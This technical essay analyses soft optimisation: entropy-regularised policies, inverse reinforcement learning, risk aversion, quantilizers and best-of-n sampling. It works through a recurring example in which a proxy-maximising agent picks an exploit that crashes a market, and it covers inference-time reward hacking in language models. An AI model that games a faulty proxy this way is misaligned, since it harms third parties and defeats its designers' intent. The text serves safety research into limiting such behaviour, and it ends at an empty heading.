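Ortega and Braun model a decision-maker with limited resources, who starts with default probabilities π₀ and uses resources to change them. They assume that narrowing the possibilities to an event takes more resources the less probable the event was, that the amount depends only on that probability, and that the amounts for successive steps add up. The amount must then be proportional to −ln p, where p is the event's probability, so narrowing to an event of probability 1/4 takes twice as much as narrowing to one of probability 1/2.

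With τ as the price per nat, the decision-maker maximises

E_π[U] − τ KL(π‖π₀),

and the solution is the exponential tilting of π₀ towards high scores. As thinking becomes free, τ falls to zero and the choice settles on the maximum. As it becomes very expensive, the decision-maker stays with its default.

Solving this problem explicitly would take a decision-maker more work than just maximising. Ortega and Braun avoid this paradox with a simpler model, in which the decision-maker draws options at random, remembers the best so far, and stops when resources run out. They prove that the resulting distribution and the tilted one converge as the number of draws grows, although by then both are concentrating on the highest-scoring option.

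In the four-plan example, an agent that draws n plans from the reference and keeps the one with the highest proxy score chooses the exploit with probability 1 − 0.999ⁿ. That is 1% for ten draws, 9.5% for a hundred and 63% for a thousand. The agent limits its search only because searching is hard, so making search easier makes the agent more dangerous. A designer who wants caution has to choose τ for a reason other than the difficulty of searching, even though the formula is the same.

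### Searching for a hidden goal without a memory

Icard finds that finite memory gives an agent a reason to randomise even if deliberation takes no time or effort. In one of his examples, a driver will meet 35 stop signs. Skipping a sign carries a 10% chance of a ticket that costs 20, and stopping K times costs 1.1^K in wear on the car. The best plan is to stop 32 times and skip three signs, at an expected cost of 27.1. A driver who can't remember earlier stops can't follow that plan, but can approximate it by skipping each sign with probability 0.1. This has an expected cost of 27.4, compared with 28.1 for always stopping and 70 for always skipping.

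The best-known attempt to derive entropy regularisation from uncertainty about the goal has a similar structure. Eysenbach and Levine (2019), in *If MaxEnt RL is the Answer, What is the Question?*, consider an agent that must hit a hidden goal and keeps trying until it does. It believes that the goal is g with probability p(g), and it uses the same policy on every try. If the goal is g, the expected number of tries is 1/π(g), so the agent should minimise

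Σ p(g)/π(g), subject to Σ π(g) = 1.

Setting the derivative with respect to each π(g) equal to a common constant makes p(g)/π(g)² the same for every goal, so π(g) is proportional to √p(g). An entropy-regularised policy with τ = 1 gives the same probabilities if each goal's score is ½ ln p(g).

Suppose a cookie is in the left jar with probability 0.9 and in the right jar with probability 0.1. These are the expected numbers of tries:

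| Way of searching | Expected tries |
|---|---|
| Always the left jar | Infinite |
| Each jar with probability 0.5 | 2 |
| Left 0.9, right 0.1 | 2 |
| Left 0.75, right 0.25 (square-root rule) | 1.6 |
| Left first, then right | 1.1 |

The policy in the last row remembers one failed try and beats every memoryless policy. Eysenbach and Levine acknowledge that the no-memory assumption is strong, but defend it for settings where a failure gives no information about the true task.

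Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues (2021), in *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult*, studied the same structure in reinforcement learning, which trains agents through rewards. Their agent had to name the item of clothing in a picture and could keep guessing until it was right. A standard algorithm learned to give one label per picture, so when it mislabeled a new picture, it kept repeating the same wrong guess. Agents that guessed randomly after a first mistake did better. So did agents that worked by elimination, which Ghosh and colleagues show is the optimal strategy. They also prove that an agent trained with an entropy bonus, which rewards randomness, can do arbitrarily worse than the best policy, because the added randomness doesn't depend on what the agent is unsure about. In a maze, for example, a good agent might act deterministically where the layout resembles its training and explore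 at random where it does not.

The derivation relies on two further premises that matter for over-commitment. The first is that a failed try wastes only time, which is true of opening an empty jar but not of causing a market crash. The second is that the score encodes a belief about the goal. Eysenbach and Levine suggest that entropy regularisation may work well because it always solves *some* hidden-goal problem. For a proxy U, the implied belief is proportional to exp(2U/τ). With the four plans and τ = 1, an agent with that belief would think the exploit over a million times likelier than plan 3 to be what the designer wants. The derivation therefore turns a high proxy score into near-certainty about the goal, even though it is uncertain whether the score reflects the goal.

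### Inferring an objective from behaviour

Entropy is used differently in inverse reinforcement learning, which infers the rewards that would explain a demonstrator's behavior. The observer uses maximum entropy to form beliefs about the demonstrator.

*Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008) applies the maximum entropy principle to the routes of taxi drivers in Pittsburgh. It describes each route by 22 features, such as miles of motorway and number of left turns, and assumes that a route's reward is a weighted sum of its features, θ·f. Many distributions over routes reproduce the drivers' average features. The one with the highest entropy gives each route a probability proportional to exp(θ·f), so the Lagrange multipliers are also the reward weights. The fitting procedure raises the weight of any feature that the drivers use more than the model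 predicts, and lowers the others, until the averages match.

The data covered more than 100,000 miles of driving by 25 drivers. On 7,403 trips held back for testing, the model's most likely route shared an average of 78.8% of its distance with the driver's actual route. The best rival method reached 77.7%, and predicting the fastest route reached 72.4%. A later version, maximum causal entropy, handles settings where actions have uncertain results. It was the most popular form of inverse reinforcement learning by 2022, according to *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Gleave and Toyer, 2022).

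If the true reward is a weighted sum of the recorded features, a learner that matches the drivers' average features is guaranteed to earn the same expected reward as they do, whatever the weights are. Matching may require a mixture of routes, so randomness is useful here. Like the coin flip, the mixture protects the average reward under every candidate objective. But any distribution with the right averages has this guarantee, including those with low entropy, and the guarantee no longer holds if the drivers care about something that nobody recorded.

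Behaviour only partly reveals the reward. For a single softmax choice, U(a) = τ ln π(a) plus a constant. Someone who picks one action nine times as often as another therefore values it more by 2.2τ, but τ can't be recovered from the data. A demonstrator who never errs reveals even less. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) observes that such behaviour identifies the best action but not how much better it is.

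Sequences of choices add another ambiguity. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, prove that even when τ is known, a policy is compatible with every reward of the form

r(s, a) = τ ln π(a|s) + v(s) − γE[v(s′)],

where s is the current state, s′ is the next one, γ is the discount on future rewards and v is any function at all. With 10 states and 4 actions in each, the reward has 40 unknown values while the policy supplies only 30 independent probabilities, which leaves 10 free. The observer can't tell whether someone likes an action for its own sake or for where it leads. Two such rewards explain the old behaviour equally well, but they can recommend different actions once the consequences of actions change. Watching the same person under two discount rates, or in sufficiently different environments, can determine the reward up to a constant.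 *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the analysis to much more general sets of states and actions, where behaviour also says nothing about the reward for things the demonstrator never does.

All of this assumes that the model of the demonstrator is right. Suppose the reference probabilities in the four-plan example describe a human trader, and an observer applies the softmax model with τ = 1. The observer infers that the exploit is worth 6.6 less than plan 1 and correctly concludes that it is bad. But the observer also infers that plan 3 is worth 2.7 less than plan 1, when it is actually worth 2 more. The trader may rarely choose plan 3 because it is hard to think of, but an observer using the softmax model would take this as evidence that the trader dislikes it.

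Skalse and Abate (2024) argue in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that no realistic model of human behaviour will be free of such errors. Learning the model and the reward together doesn't remove the problem. A person who maximises U acts exactly like one who minimises −U, and Skalse and Abate cite a 2018 proof by Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann that a learner that prefers simple joint explanations will always face degenerate solutions. In every case the observer is left with a set of candidate objectives, and the linearity argument applies again to an agent that assigns probabilities to them.

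### Risk aversion favours compromise

A designer who worries about terrible outcomes may want risk aversion rather than randomness. Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) proposes training AI systems to treat resources as having diminishing marginal utility, so that they would choose $40 for sure over a 50% chance of $100. Forethought notes that this is compatible with expected utility maximisation. The linearity argument therefore still applies, so a risk-averse agent of this kind never needs to randomise.

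The same idea can apply to doubt about the objective. Suppose an agent values a true score of v at −exp(−v/10), which penalises losses more than it rewards equal gains. When z scores −1 under both objectives, its value is −1.11, while x, y and the coin flip are all worth −1.54. This agent therefore chooses z, whereas the minimax agent chose the coin flip. It would choose z at any score above about −4.3.

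In the four-plan example, suppose the agent gives probability p to the exploit being worth −20 and otherwise expects it to be worth 10. A risk-neutral agent prefers plan 3 once p exceeds 23%. With the risk-averse valuation, 5.3% is enough. But an agent that fully trusts the proxy has p = 0, so it chooses the exploit no matter how risk-averse it is.

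## Which reward errors can an entropy-regularised policy withstand?

An entropy-regularised policy is the best defence against an imaginary adversary who can lower the scores of some actions only by raising the scores of others. The policy therefore has a performance guarantee when the proxy overrates some actions and underrates others by enough to compensate. The guarantee does not directly cover a proxy that only overrates actions.

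### Deriving the softmax policy

The derivation is easiest with the objective that Ortega and Braun used for costly thinking:

E_π[U] − τ KL(π‖π₀).

Its solution is the exponentially tilted reference, here called π*:

π*(a) = π₀(a) exp(U(a)/τ) / Z, where Z = Σ π₀(a) exp(U(a)/τ).

To see why, take logarithms to get U(a) = τ ln[π*(a)/π₀(a)] + τ ln Z. Substituting this into the objective gives, for any policy π,

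E_π[U] − τ KL(π‖π₀) = τ ln Z − τ KL(π‖π*).

The first term on the right is the same for every policy, and the second is zero only when π equals π*. So π* is the only maximiser, and the objective's highest value is τ ln Z.

With a uniform reference over n actions, the objective is the expected score plus τ times entropy, minus the constant τ ln n. The constant doesn't affect which policy is best, so the entropy-regularised policy is the softmax rule, with π(a) proportional to exp(U(a)/τ).

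In a task with many steps, the same formula applies in each state. U(a) is then the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the next state, and that value includes expected future entropy.

### An adversary who edits the scores

Ortega and Lee (2014), in *An Adversarial Interpretation of Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality*, showed that maximising this objective is equivalent to playing a game against an adversary. The agent commits to a policy, and the adversary then subtracts Δ(a) from the score of each action, where a negative Δ(a) raises the score. The adversary incurs a penalty that grows exponentially with the size of each cut.

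Brekelmans, Genewein and colleagues (2022), in *Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary*, turned the penalty into a limit. The adversary may make any changes that satisfy

Σ π₀(a) exp(Δ(a)/τ) ≤ 1.

The altered scores U − Δ that meet this condition form the robust set. To see what the limit guarantees, compare the expected cut with the KL divergence:

E_π[Δ]/τ − KL(π‖π₀) = E_π[ln(π₀ exp(Δ/τ)/π)] ≤ ln Σ π₀ exp(Δ/τ) ≤ 0.

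The first inequality holds because the average of a logarithm is never more than the logarithm of the average. The expected cut is therefore at most τ KL(π‖π₀), so

E_π[U − Δ] ≥ E_π[U] − τ KL(π‖π₀).

The adversary reaches this lower bound by choosing Δ(a) = τ ln[π(a)/π₀(a)], which lowers the scores of actions that the policy makes more likely than the reference does and raises the rest. So the regularised objective equals the policy's worst average score over the robust set, and the policy that maximises it is the minimax choice.

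For the optimal policy, the worst-case change is U(a) − τ ln Z, and subtracting it from U(a) leaves every action with the same score, τ ln Z. The agent is then indifferent between its actions. Ortega and Lee note that the same is true of players in a Nash equilibrium, where neither side can gain by changing its strategy alone. If the agent had put more probability on one action, the adversary would have cut that action's score further.

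In *Regularized Policies are Reward Robust*, Husain, Ciosek and Tomioka (2021) extended the result to any convex penalty and to multi-step tasks. They describe the regularised policy as optimal for the worst-case reward. This is true but uninformative in the entropy case, because the worst-case reward makes the agent indifferent and so every policy is optimal for it, which leaves the lower bound as the useful part of the result.

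In *Twice regularized MDPs and the equivalence between robustness and regularization*, Derman, Geist and Mannor (2021) worked in the opposite direction, starting with a set of possible rewards and deriving the penalty that protects against it. This order is more natural for a designer worried about a faulty proxy, because someone who chooses an entropy term first has to hope that the real errors fall within the set it protects against.

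### The four plans with a uniform reference

Suppose an agent chooses among the four plans from the earlier example with a uniform reference and τ = 2. The exploit's weight is exp(10/2) = 148.4, while the other three weights add up to 8.8.

| Plan | Proxy score | Probability | Adversary's change | Altered score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.010 | +6.34 | 7.34 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.017 | +5.34 | 7.34 |
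| 3 | 3 | 0.028 | +4.34 | 7.34 |
| 4 (the exploit) | 10 | 0.944 | −2.66 | 7.34 |

The agent takes the exploit 94% of the time, so its true average is −18.7. It is guaranteed an average of at least 7.34 for any scores in the robust set.

The adversary raises the scores of the first three plans because this lets it cut the exploit's score further without exceeding the limit. The agent rarely takes those three plans, so their higher scores help it little.

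The guarantee does hold for some patterns of error. If the exploit is really worth 2 less than its score and each other plan is worth 2 more, the average of exp(Δ/τ) is 0.25e + 0.75/e = 0.96, which is within the limit. The policy's true average would then be 7.79.

### Why overrating alone falls outside the set

If the adversary lowers one action's score and leaves the others alone, the sum in the limit becomes

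1 − π₀(a) + π₀(a) exp(Δ(a)/τ),

which is above 1 for any cut, however small. The exploit's real error is a cut of 30 with no change elsewhere. At τ = 2, that makes the sum about 817,000.

Raising the temperature doesn't help, because the sum stays above 1 at every τ. The same inequality about averages and logarithms gives a stronger restriction, which is that the average of Δ under the reference can never be positive. So the robust set contains only errors that leave the reference policy's true average at least as high as its proxy average. It doesn't cover the errors that concern a designer who fears the proxy overrates even ordinary behaviour on average.

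The cut to any single action also cannot exceed τ ln(1/π₀(a)), because π₀(a) exp(Δ(a)/τ) cannot exceed 1 even if the other scores rise without limit. For the exploit, this limit is 2 ln 4 ≈ 2.77, less than a tenth of the actual error.

This guarantee does not apply when the proxy only overrates, but the policy won't necessarily do badly in that case. A bound with an extra term does apply to one-sided errors.

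Brekelmans and colleagues illustrate the compensation in a grid world, where an agent earns 5 for reaching a goal and loses 1 for stepping into water. In the square beside the goal, the worst-case adversary lowers the reward for moving towards the goal and raises the reward for moving towards the water. They suggest that an agent could use regularisation to account for doubt about a learned reward. This is reasonable if the learned reward errs in both directions. But the errors that optimisation finds are mostly overestimates, and underestimates elsewhere may not balance them.

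### One plan or a hundred?

Softmax probabilities, like uniform beliefs, depend on how someone lists the options. Suppose the list contains 100 variants of plan 1, all with the same score and true value. Their combined weight is 165 instead of 1.65, and the exploit's probability drops from 94% to 46%. The true average improves from −18.7 to −8.7, although only the list has changed. With about 9,000 variants, the exploit's probability would fall below 1%. Listing ten variants of the exploit instead would raise their combined probability to 99.4%.

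With 103 equally likely entries in the reference, the guaranteed average also falls, from 7.34 to 2.27, and the adversary's worst-case cut to the exploit grows from 2.66 to 7.73.

This problem also affects ordinary reinforcement learning. Mohammadpour, Frejinger and Bacon (2024), in *Decoupling regularization from the action space*, point out that changing the number of actions doesn't affect unregularised methods but can severely affect regularised ones. Choosing a temperature for each task can compensate, but not if the number of available actions varies from state to state. They therefore propose rules for setting the temperature that keep the level of regularisation consistent. These rules control how strongly the agent regularises, but they don't determine whether plan 1 should count once or a hundred times.

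For the original list of four plans, no temperature produces a good result. As τ rises, the policy approaches the uniform distribution, whose average true reward is −3.5, and lower temperatures do worse. The exploit always has at least a 25% chance, because the uniform reference assigns crashing the market the same probability as any other plan.

### Why the constant matters

Eysenbach and Levine (2021), in *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems*, used entropy itself instead of KL divergence from a uniform reference. The two objectives choose the same policy, but the missing constant changes the guarantee. Without the reference probabilities, the limit on the adversary becomes

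Σ exp(Δ(a)/τ) ≤ 1.

Every term in this sum is positive, so with more than one action, each term must be below 1. The adversary therefore has to raise every score, and the original proxy is not in the robust set. In the four-plan example, the entropy-regularised objective has a value of 10.12. No policy can average more than 10 on the original scores, so a guarantee of 10.12 can apply only to higher scores.

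In this version, a higher temperature also leaves fewer rewards in the set. If the adversary treats all four plans alike, it must raise each score by at least τ ln 4, which is 2.77 at τ = 2 and 5.55 at τ = 4. In an appendix, Eysenbach and Levine therefore reported the "somewhat surprising result" that more entropy regularisation makes a policy less robust. Their main text, however, recommended a larger entropy coefficient (here called the temperature) to enlarge the set of environments in which an agent is robust.

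Brekelmans and colleagues corrected this by restoring the reference. The set then includes the original proxy and allows some scores to fall, and it grows with temperature, as one would expect. As the set grows, the guaranteed score falls. For the four plans, doubling τ from 2 to 4 reduces the guaranteed average from 7.34 to 5.84.

### What the 2021 experiments tested

Eysenbach and Levine also ran simulations, most of which changed the environment after training but kept the goal the same. In one, a robot arm learned to push a puck to a target, and three blocks then appeared across the usual route. Over 100 test episodes, the policy from standard training almost always hit the blocks, while the entropy-regularised policy often went around them because it had learned many routes and some were still open.

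In another task, a robot had to insert a peg into a hole, and a search algorithm looked for the worst place to move the hole. Both policies succeeded nearly every time when the shift was small. At 1.5 and 2 centimetres only the entropy-regularised policy still worked, and beyond that neither did. A third test moved the puck partway through an episode, and only the policy trained with the largest entropy coefficient handled large displacements.

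These results support the idea that varied behaviour helps a robot cope with unexpected physical conditions. They provide little evidence about whether it helps with faulty objectives, because the robot's goal was correct throughout and a blocked route only wasted an attempt.

One experiment did change the reward. On four simulated control tasks, with five training runs each, both entropy-regularised and standard training achieved high ordinary reward, but only the regularised policy did well under the worst-case reward, r − ln π, where r is the original reward. The average of this worst-case reward is the original expected reward plus the policy's entropy, which is what entropy-regularised training maximises. The result therefore confirms that the algorithm optimises its objective, but it is weak evidence that the objective protects against realistic reward errors.

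Eysenbach and Levine also ran a smaller experiment closer to a designer's problem, in which any of several reward functions might be the right one. They generated ten problems, each with five actions and five candidate reward functions. Their method looked for a single pessimistic reward whose robust set contained all five candidates, then applied the softmax rule to it. It achieved 91% of the best possible worst-case score on average, compared with 60% for choosing uniformly at random and 56% for choosing the action whose lowest candidate score was highest.

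This method can deal with overrating because the designer puts the pessimism into the reward. If one candidate reward in the four-plan example gave the exploit −20, the pessimistic reward would have to score it at −20 or lower, and the agent would almost never take it. But the designer has to think of that candidate beforehand.

### How an entropy bonus can mislead

The entropy term can make an agent perform worse even when the reward is correct. *When Maximum Entropy Misleads Policy Optimization* (Zhang, Chang and Gao, 2025) gives an example in which an agent chooses between two states and then picks a number between −1 and 1. In the good state, a number between −0.1 and 0.1 earns 1, and any other number earns −20. In the bad state, every number earns −1. The best policy is to enter the good state and pick a number near zero.

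At τ = 1, an entropy-regularised agent prefers the bad state because there it can spread its choice over the whole range, which is ten times as wide as the safe window in the good state. The wider range adds ln 10 ≈ 2.30 to the entropy bonus, more than the reward difference of 2. Soft actor-critic (SAC), a widely used entropy-regularised algorithm, did learn to enter the bad state. PPO, a common algorithm that Zhang and colleagues used to represent methods without the maximum-entropy objective, learned to enter the good one.

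They also prove that, in any decision problem with continuous actions, one can insert extra states that leave the truly optimal policy unchanged but make the entropy-regularised optimum follow any chosen behaviour, including the worst available. More training would not help, because this optimum is the policy the algorithm is designed to find.

The inserted states are artificial, but Zhang and colleagues found the same pattern in simulated control tasks. SAC did worse than PPO at steering a fast vehicle, flying a quadrotor (a drone with four rotors) and controlling a four-legged robot. At one point when the vehicle was about to leave its path, SAC steered it further away, towards states where many actions were about equally good because none could rescue it. PPO braked and steered back. When Zhang and colleagues modified SAC to ignore the entropy term wherever it distorted the value estimates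 too much, its performance on the vehicle and quadrotor tasks mostly recovered.

This again results from the uniform reference, which assigns every action equal probability and so penalises precision even where only precise behaviour is safe.

### Exploration and caution pull in different directions

Many engineers add an entropy term to encourage exploration, so that an agent doesn't settle too early on a mediocre strategy. This can work well. In the same experiments, SAC outperformed PPO on three other tasks, including Hopper, in which a one-legged robot learns to move forward. At one point in training, SAC leaned the robot forward even though a more stable pose had a higher estimated plain reward. Leaning forward was risky, but it led to higher rewards later.

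An agent explores to find higher proxy scores, and if the proxy is faulty, the highest score may come from an exploit. An agent that picks uniformly at random from the four plans five times has a 76% chance of trying the exploit at least once, compared with 0.5% if it draws five times from the original reference. If the designer then turns off the entropy term and lets the agent maximise the proxy score, the early randomness will have made the bad outcome more likely.

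Using entropy for caution requires different choices from using it for exploration. The policy has to stay random after training, because the guarantee applies to the random policy. An agent that always takes the softmax policy's most probable action is a maximiser. The temperature also has to reflect how wrong the proxy might be, whereas for exploration a designer can choose whatever temperature speeds up learning. Many implementations adjust the temperature automatically to keep entropy at a target level. Multiplying every proxy score by ten then multiplies the temperature by ten and leaves the policy unchanged, whether or not the errors have grown.

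## What does a quantilizer guarantee?

A quantilizer's expected loss from proxy error is at most 1/q times the expected loss from following the reference distribution. This bound holds whichever actions the proxy overrates, provided it never underrates one. The guarantee for entropy-regularised policies does not cover such a proxy.

The top fraction q consists of the actions with the highest proxy scores, taken in descending order until their reference probabilities add up to q. Only as much of the last action's probability is counted as fits. Dividing each of these probabilities by q makes them add up to one. At q = 1, the agent follows the reference distribution. As q approaches zero, it becomes a maximiser of the proxy score over the actions that have nonzero reference probability.

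MIRI describes the method as a formal version of satisficing, which means accepting a good enough action instead of looking for the best. An agent that accepts any plan with a score of at least 3 could still take the exploit every time. A quantilizer with q = 0.05 can't, because it has to choose plan 3 and the exploit in their reference proportions, 49 to 1.

### The bound on cost

A quantilizer either drops an action or multiplies its reference probability by at most 1/q, so

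π_q(a) ≤ π₀(a)/q.

Multiplying both sides by a non-negative cost c(a) and adding up over all actions gives Taylor's first result:

E_{π_q}[c] ≤ E_{π₀}[c]/q.

The designer doesn't need to know which actions the proxy overrates, as long as those errors do little harm on average when actions are drawn from the reference. In one of MIRI's examples, an agent meant to cure cancer could lower cancer rates by making people die of something else. If the reference gives that plan a tiny probability, a quantilizer will rarely choose it, however well it scores.

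For the four plans, the top 5% of the reference distribution consists of the exploit (0.001) and plan 3 (0.049). Dividing by 0.05 gives them probabilities of 2% and 98%.

| q | Chance of the exploit | Average proxy score | Average true value | Cost bound (0.03/q) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 1.36 | 1.33 | 0.03 |
| 0.3 | 0.33% | 2.19 | 2.09 | 0.1 |
| 0.05 | 2% | 3.14 | 2.54 | 0.6 |
| 0.01 | 10% | 3.70 | 0.70 | 3 |
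| 0.001 | 100% | 10 | −20 | 30 |

In every row, the gap between the proxy score and the true value equals the bound exactly, because all the error is in the exploit and the exploit's probability rises by the full factor of 1/q. At q = 0.05 the agent gets nearly twice the reference's true average. At q = 0.01 it does worse than the reference, although its proxy score has gone up.

Splitting plan 1 into a hundred variants would not change any of these numbers, because the variants' reference probabilities would still add up to 0.70. Relisting the plans did change the softmax policy with a uniform reference.

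The bound is relative to the reference's average loss. If the loss from the exploit were 30,000 instead of 30, the reference would lose 30 on average and the quantilizer with q = 0.05 would lose 600. The bound also applies only to the average loss from a single decision, and a long series of decisions raises further problems.

### Why no other policy scores higher

Taylor also shows that no policy with the same protection has a higher expected proxy score than the quantilizer. Suppose a policy π keeps the expected cost at most 1/q times that of the reference policy π₀ for every non-negative cost function. One such function assigns a cost of 1 to a single action a and 0 to all the others, and for that function the condition becomes π(a) ≤ π₀(a)/q. Since a can be any action, this bound holds for every action.

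The quantilizer has the highest average score possible under these ceilings. It raises the probability of the top-scoring action to its ceiling, then does the same for the next one, and so on until the probabilities add up to one. Any policy with a lower average score has some probability on a worse action while a better one is still below its ceiling, so moving probability from the worse action to the better one would raise the average.

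The ceilings also rule out some methods that look cautious, such as adding a bonus for ordinary behaviour to the proxy score and then taking the single action with the highest total. Carey (2019) points out in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* that such methods can lead to arbitrarily severe losses, because the chosen action may be extremely rare under the reference. An agent that maximises U(a) + λ ln π₀(a) over the four plans always takes the exploit if λ is below about 1.37 and always takes plan 1 if λ is higher, so it never takes plan 3.

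### A game against an unknown objective

Taylor also derived the quantilizer as a minimax choice. The derivation assumes the designer knows only that the proxy never underrates an action, and that it overrates actions by at most k on average under the reference. The agent chooses a policy, an imaginary opponent chooses errors within that limit, and the agent then draws its action from the policy.

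The opponent does the most damage by putting all the error on the action with the highest density ratio. An error of k/π₀(a) on that action uses up the whole allowance and costs the agent k times the ratio. The worst-case true value is therefore

E_π[U] − k · max π(a)/π₀(a).

Among all policies with the same largest ratio, a quantilizer has the highest first term, so the minimax choice is a quantilizer for some value of q. If that quantilizer guarantees less than the value of doing nothing, the agent should do nothing.

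The argument also works if the designer can only bound the average size of the errors, |U − V|, without knowing their direction. This is because an opponent choosing the errors would never make an action better than it looks.

This set of errors includes the exploit, because an error of 30 on a plan with probability 0.001 adds only 0.03 to the average error. With k = 0.03, the best choice for the four plans is q = 0.05, which guarantees the 2.54 in the table. The same q is best for any k between 0.007 and 0.057. A designer who set k below 0.007 would choose q = 0.001 and take the exploit every time, so underestimating the average error by a factor of five would remove all the protection.

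The agent randomises here only because it is preparing for the worst case. *AISC team report soft optimization bayes and goodhart*, on a 2023 AI Safety Camp project, accepts that an agent with well-calibrated beliefs about the true objective should maximise expected utility. But it warns that agents can be very sensitive to how a designer specifies those beliefs. Quantilizing makes most sense when the designer can estimate the average error on ordinary actions but has no trustworthy prior over the errors on unusual ones.

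### Should the agent also skip the very top?

If the actions with the worst errors tend to score highest, it seems odd to leave them in. In the four-plan example, dropping the top 0.1% of the reference distribution removes the exploit. An agent that samples from the next 4.9% always takes plan 3 and gets a true value of 3.

But its guarantee is worse. Plan 3 now has a density ratio of 1/0.049 = 20.4, and the opponent can put all the error there, so the worst case is 3 − 0.03 × 20.4 = 2.39, compared with 2.54 for the quantilizer. A limit on the average error doesn't restrict where the error is, so an agent that relies on it gives up score without gaining safety when it skips the top plans.

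A designer who knows more can do better. *Soft optimization makes the value target bigger* (Gillen, 2023) considers an agent with a probability distribution over possible true objectives. The agent has a limit on how badly that distribution predicts true values for ordinary policies, rather than a limit on the average error. In Gillen's toy examples, the best policy is often a quantilizer, but it sometimes excludes the options with the highest estimated values because those estimates are too noisy.

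So a designer should cut off the highest-scoring actions only with evidence that their scores are less reliable, and should otherwise keep the ordinary quantilizer. A comment on Gillen's post makes the more general point that nearly every way of regularising a policy is optimal for some set of possible errors, so the choice of method should depend on which set resembles the errors that occur in practice.

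### Picking the best of n samples

The random search from the model of costly thinking (best-of-n sampling) also approximates a quantilizer. It keeps the highest-scoring of n draws from the reference, so it can choose an action a only if a is among those draws, which has probability at most nπ₀(a). The quantilizer's cost bound therefore also holds for this search, with n in place of 1/q.

With n = 20, the agent takes the exploit 1.98% of the time, just under the quantilizer's 2%. Its average proxy score is 2.78 and its average true value is 2.19. Both are lower than the quantilizer's at q = 0.05 because 36% of the time the twenty draws include neither plan 3 nor the exploit, and the agent has to take a lower-scoring plan.

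Engineers often use best-of-n sampling with language models, where the reference is the model's ordinary output and the proxy is a reward model, a model trained to score responses. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) proves a bound on how far this method falls short of a good comparison policy. One part of the bound shrinks in proportion to 1/n, because more draws are more likely to include a good response. The other part grows in proportion to √n and to the reward model's typical error on ordinary responses. In the paper's experiments on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, accuracy rose with n and then fell, while the reward model's scores remained high.

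A designer could look for the value of n at which true performance peaks. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) does this for small language models, using another reward model in place of the true objective. Outside such an experiment, the designer would need some other way to measure V, at least on a sample of responses.

Sriraman and Block (2026) derive the quantilizer differently in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*. They maximise the reward minus a penalty that applies only where the density ratio exceeds a limit M, and weight the penalty by the largest possible reward. The solution is to sample from the top 1/M of the reference distribution, which is a quantilizer with q = 1/M.

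To approximate a quantilizer, an agent can draw N responses, rank them, and return one at random from the best N/M. With M = 20 and a thousand draws, it picks one of the best fifty. If M stays fixed, extra draws make the approximation more accurate without making the agent optimise harder. In best-of-n sampling, the number of draws controls both the accuracy and how hard the agent optimises.

Sriraman and Block judge a policy by its win rate, the probability that its response is truly better than one from the reference, with ties counting as half. They argue that this suits language models because people usually compare responses instead of scoring them. They prove that best-of-n sampling is close to optimal by this measure if n is well chosen. They also prove that their quantilizer does about as well and doesn't get worse as the number of draws grows.

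However, in a win rate, a disastrous loss counts the same as a narrow one. In the four-plan example, the quantilizer with q = 0.01 beats the reference on true value 88% of the time, even though its average true value is 0.70 and the reference's is 1.33. A designer worried about market crashes needs a bound on expected cost.

### When the proxy can also underrate

Taylor's cost bound allows only costs. Carey considered proxies that also miss benefits. He defined the hidden reward of an action as V − U, which is −c in the notation used here, and assumed that its average under the reference is at least −k. The idea is that a teacher may leave something out of the stated objective but will not keep getting it wrong in demonstrations. Hidden benefits can then offset hidden costs, which a limit on the average size of the errors would not allow.

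Carey's theorems identify the policy with the best guarantee in three situations:

| Hidden reward | Best policy | Guaranteed true average |
|---|---|---|
| Never above b | A quantilizer for some q | E_{π_q}[U] − k/q − b(1 − q)/q |
| Never below −d | The maximiser or the reference | max U − d, or E_{π₀}[U] − k |
| No limit in either direction | The reference | E_{π₀}[U] − k |

If b is zero, the first row is Taylor's result. For a larger b, the proof uses the amount by which each hidden reward falls below b. This shortfall is never negative, so Taylor's bound applies to it. Its average is at most b + k under the reference, so its average under the quantilizer is at most (b + k)/q.

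Even small hidden benefits can ruin the guarantee. In the four-plan example with k = 0.03 and q = 0.05, allowing plans to be worth up to 1 more than their scores lowers the guaranteed value from 2.54 to −16.46. In the worst case, plans 1 and 2 are each worth 1 more than they score, while plan 3 and the exploit are each worth 19.6 less. The reference picks plans 1 and 2 often enough for their gains to offset the losses, but the quantilizer never picks them. The best guarantee is now 1.33, which comes from following the reference.

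In the second row, errors can lower an action's value by at most d but can raise it enormously. An opponent can put a huge benefit on an action that the quantilizer leaves out, and then subtract d from every action it uses. The quantilizer is therefore guaranteed only its proxy score minus d. The maximiser's guarantee is higher because its proxy score is higher. If a quantilizer keeps some probability on every action, its guarantee is no better than a weighted average of the two in the table, so one of the extremes is always at least as good.

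If the opponent can assign costs without limit, every policy except the reference can lose an unlimited amount. Such a policy must take some action more often than the reference does and another less often. The opponent can give the first action a huge cost and balance it with a huge benefit on the second.

Taylor had raised a related worry about butterfly effects. Ordinary actions may have large consequences that nobody notices, some very good and some very bad. If these roughly cancel out, a person who acts normally does no harm on average. But a quantilizer may keep most of the hidden harms and lose the hidden benefits. MIRI's announcement accordingly notes that quantilizers do poorly in cases where ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low expected utility.

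Suppose every ordinary action does either 1,000 units of hidden good or 1,000 units of hidden harm, with equal probability. The harm alone averages 500 under the reference, so at q = 0.05 the cost bound allows an average harm of 10,000, which is useless. The quantilizer may still do fine, because if the hidden effects are unrelated to the proxy score, they will also cancel out among the top 5% of actions. They won't cancel out if high scores tend to come with hidden harm, for example if the stock-market agent's most profitable trades hurt other people most. A designer who can't rule that out has no guarantee that the quantilizer will avoid large hidden harm.

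### Early experiments

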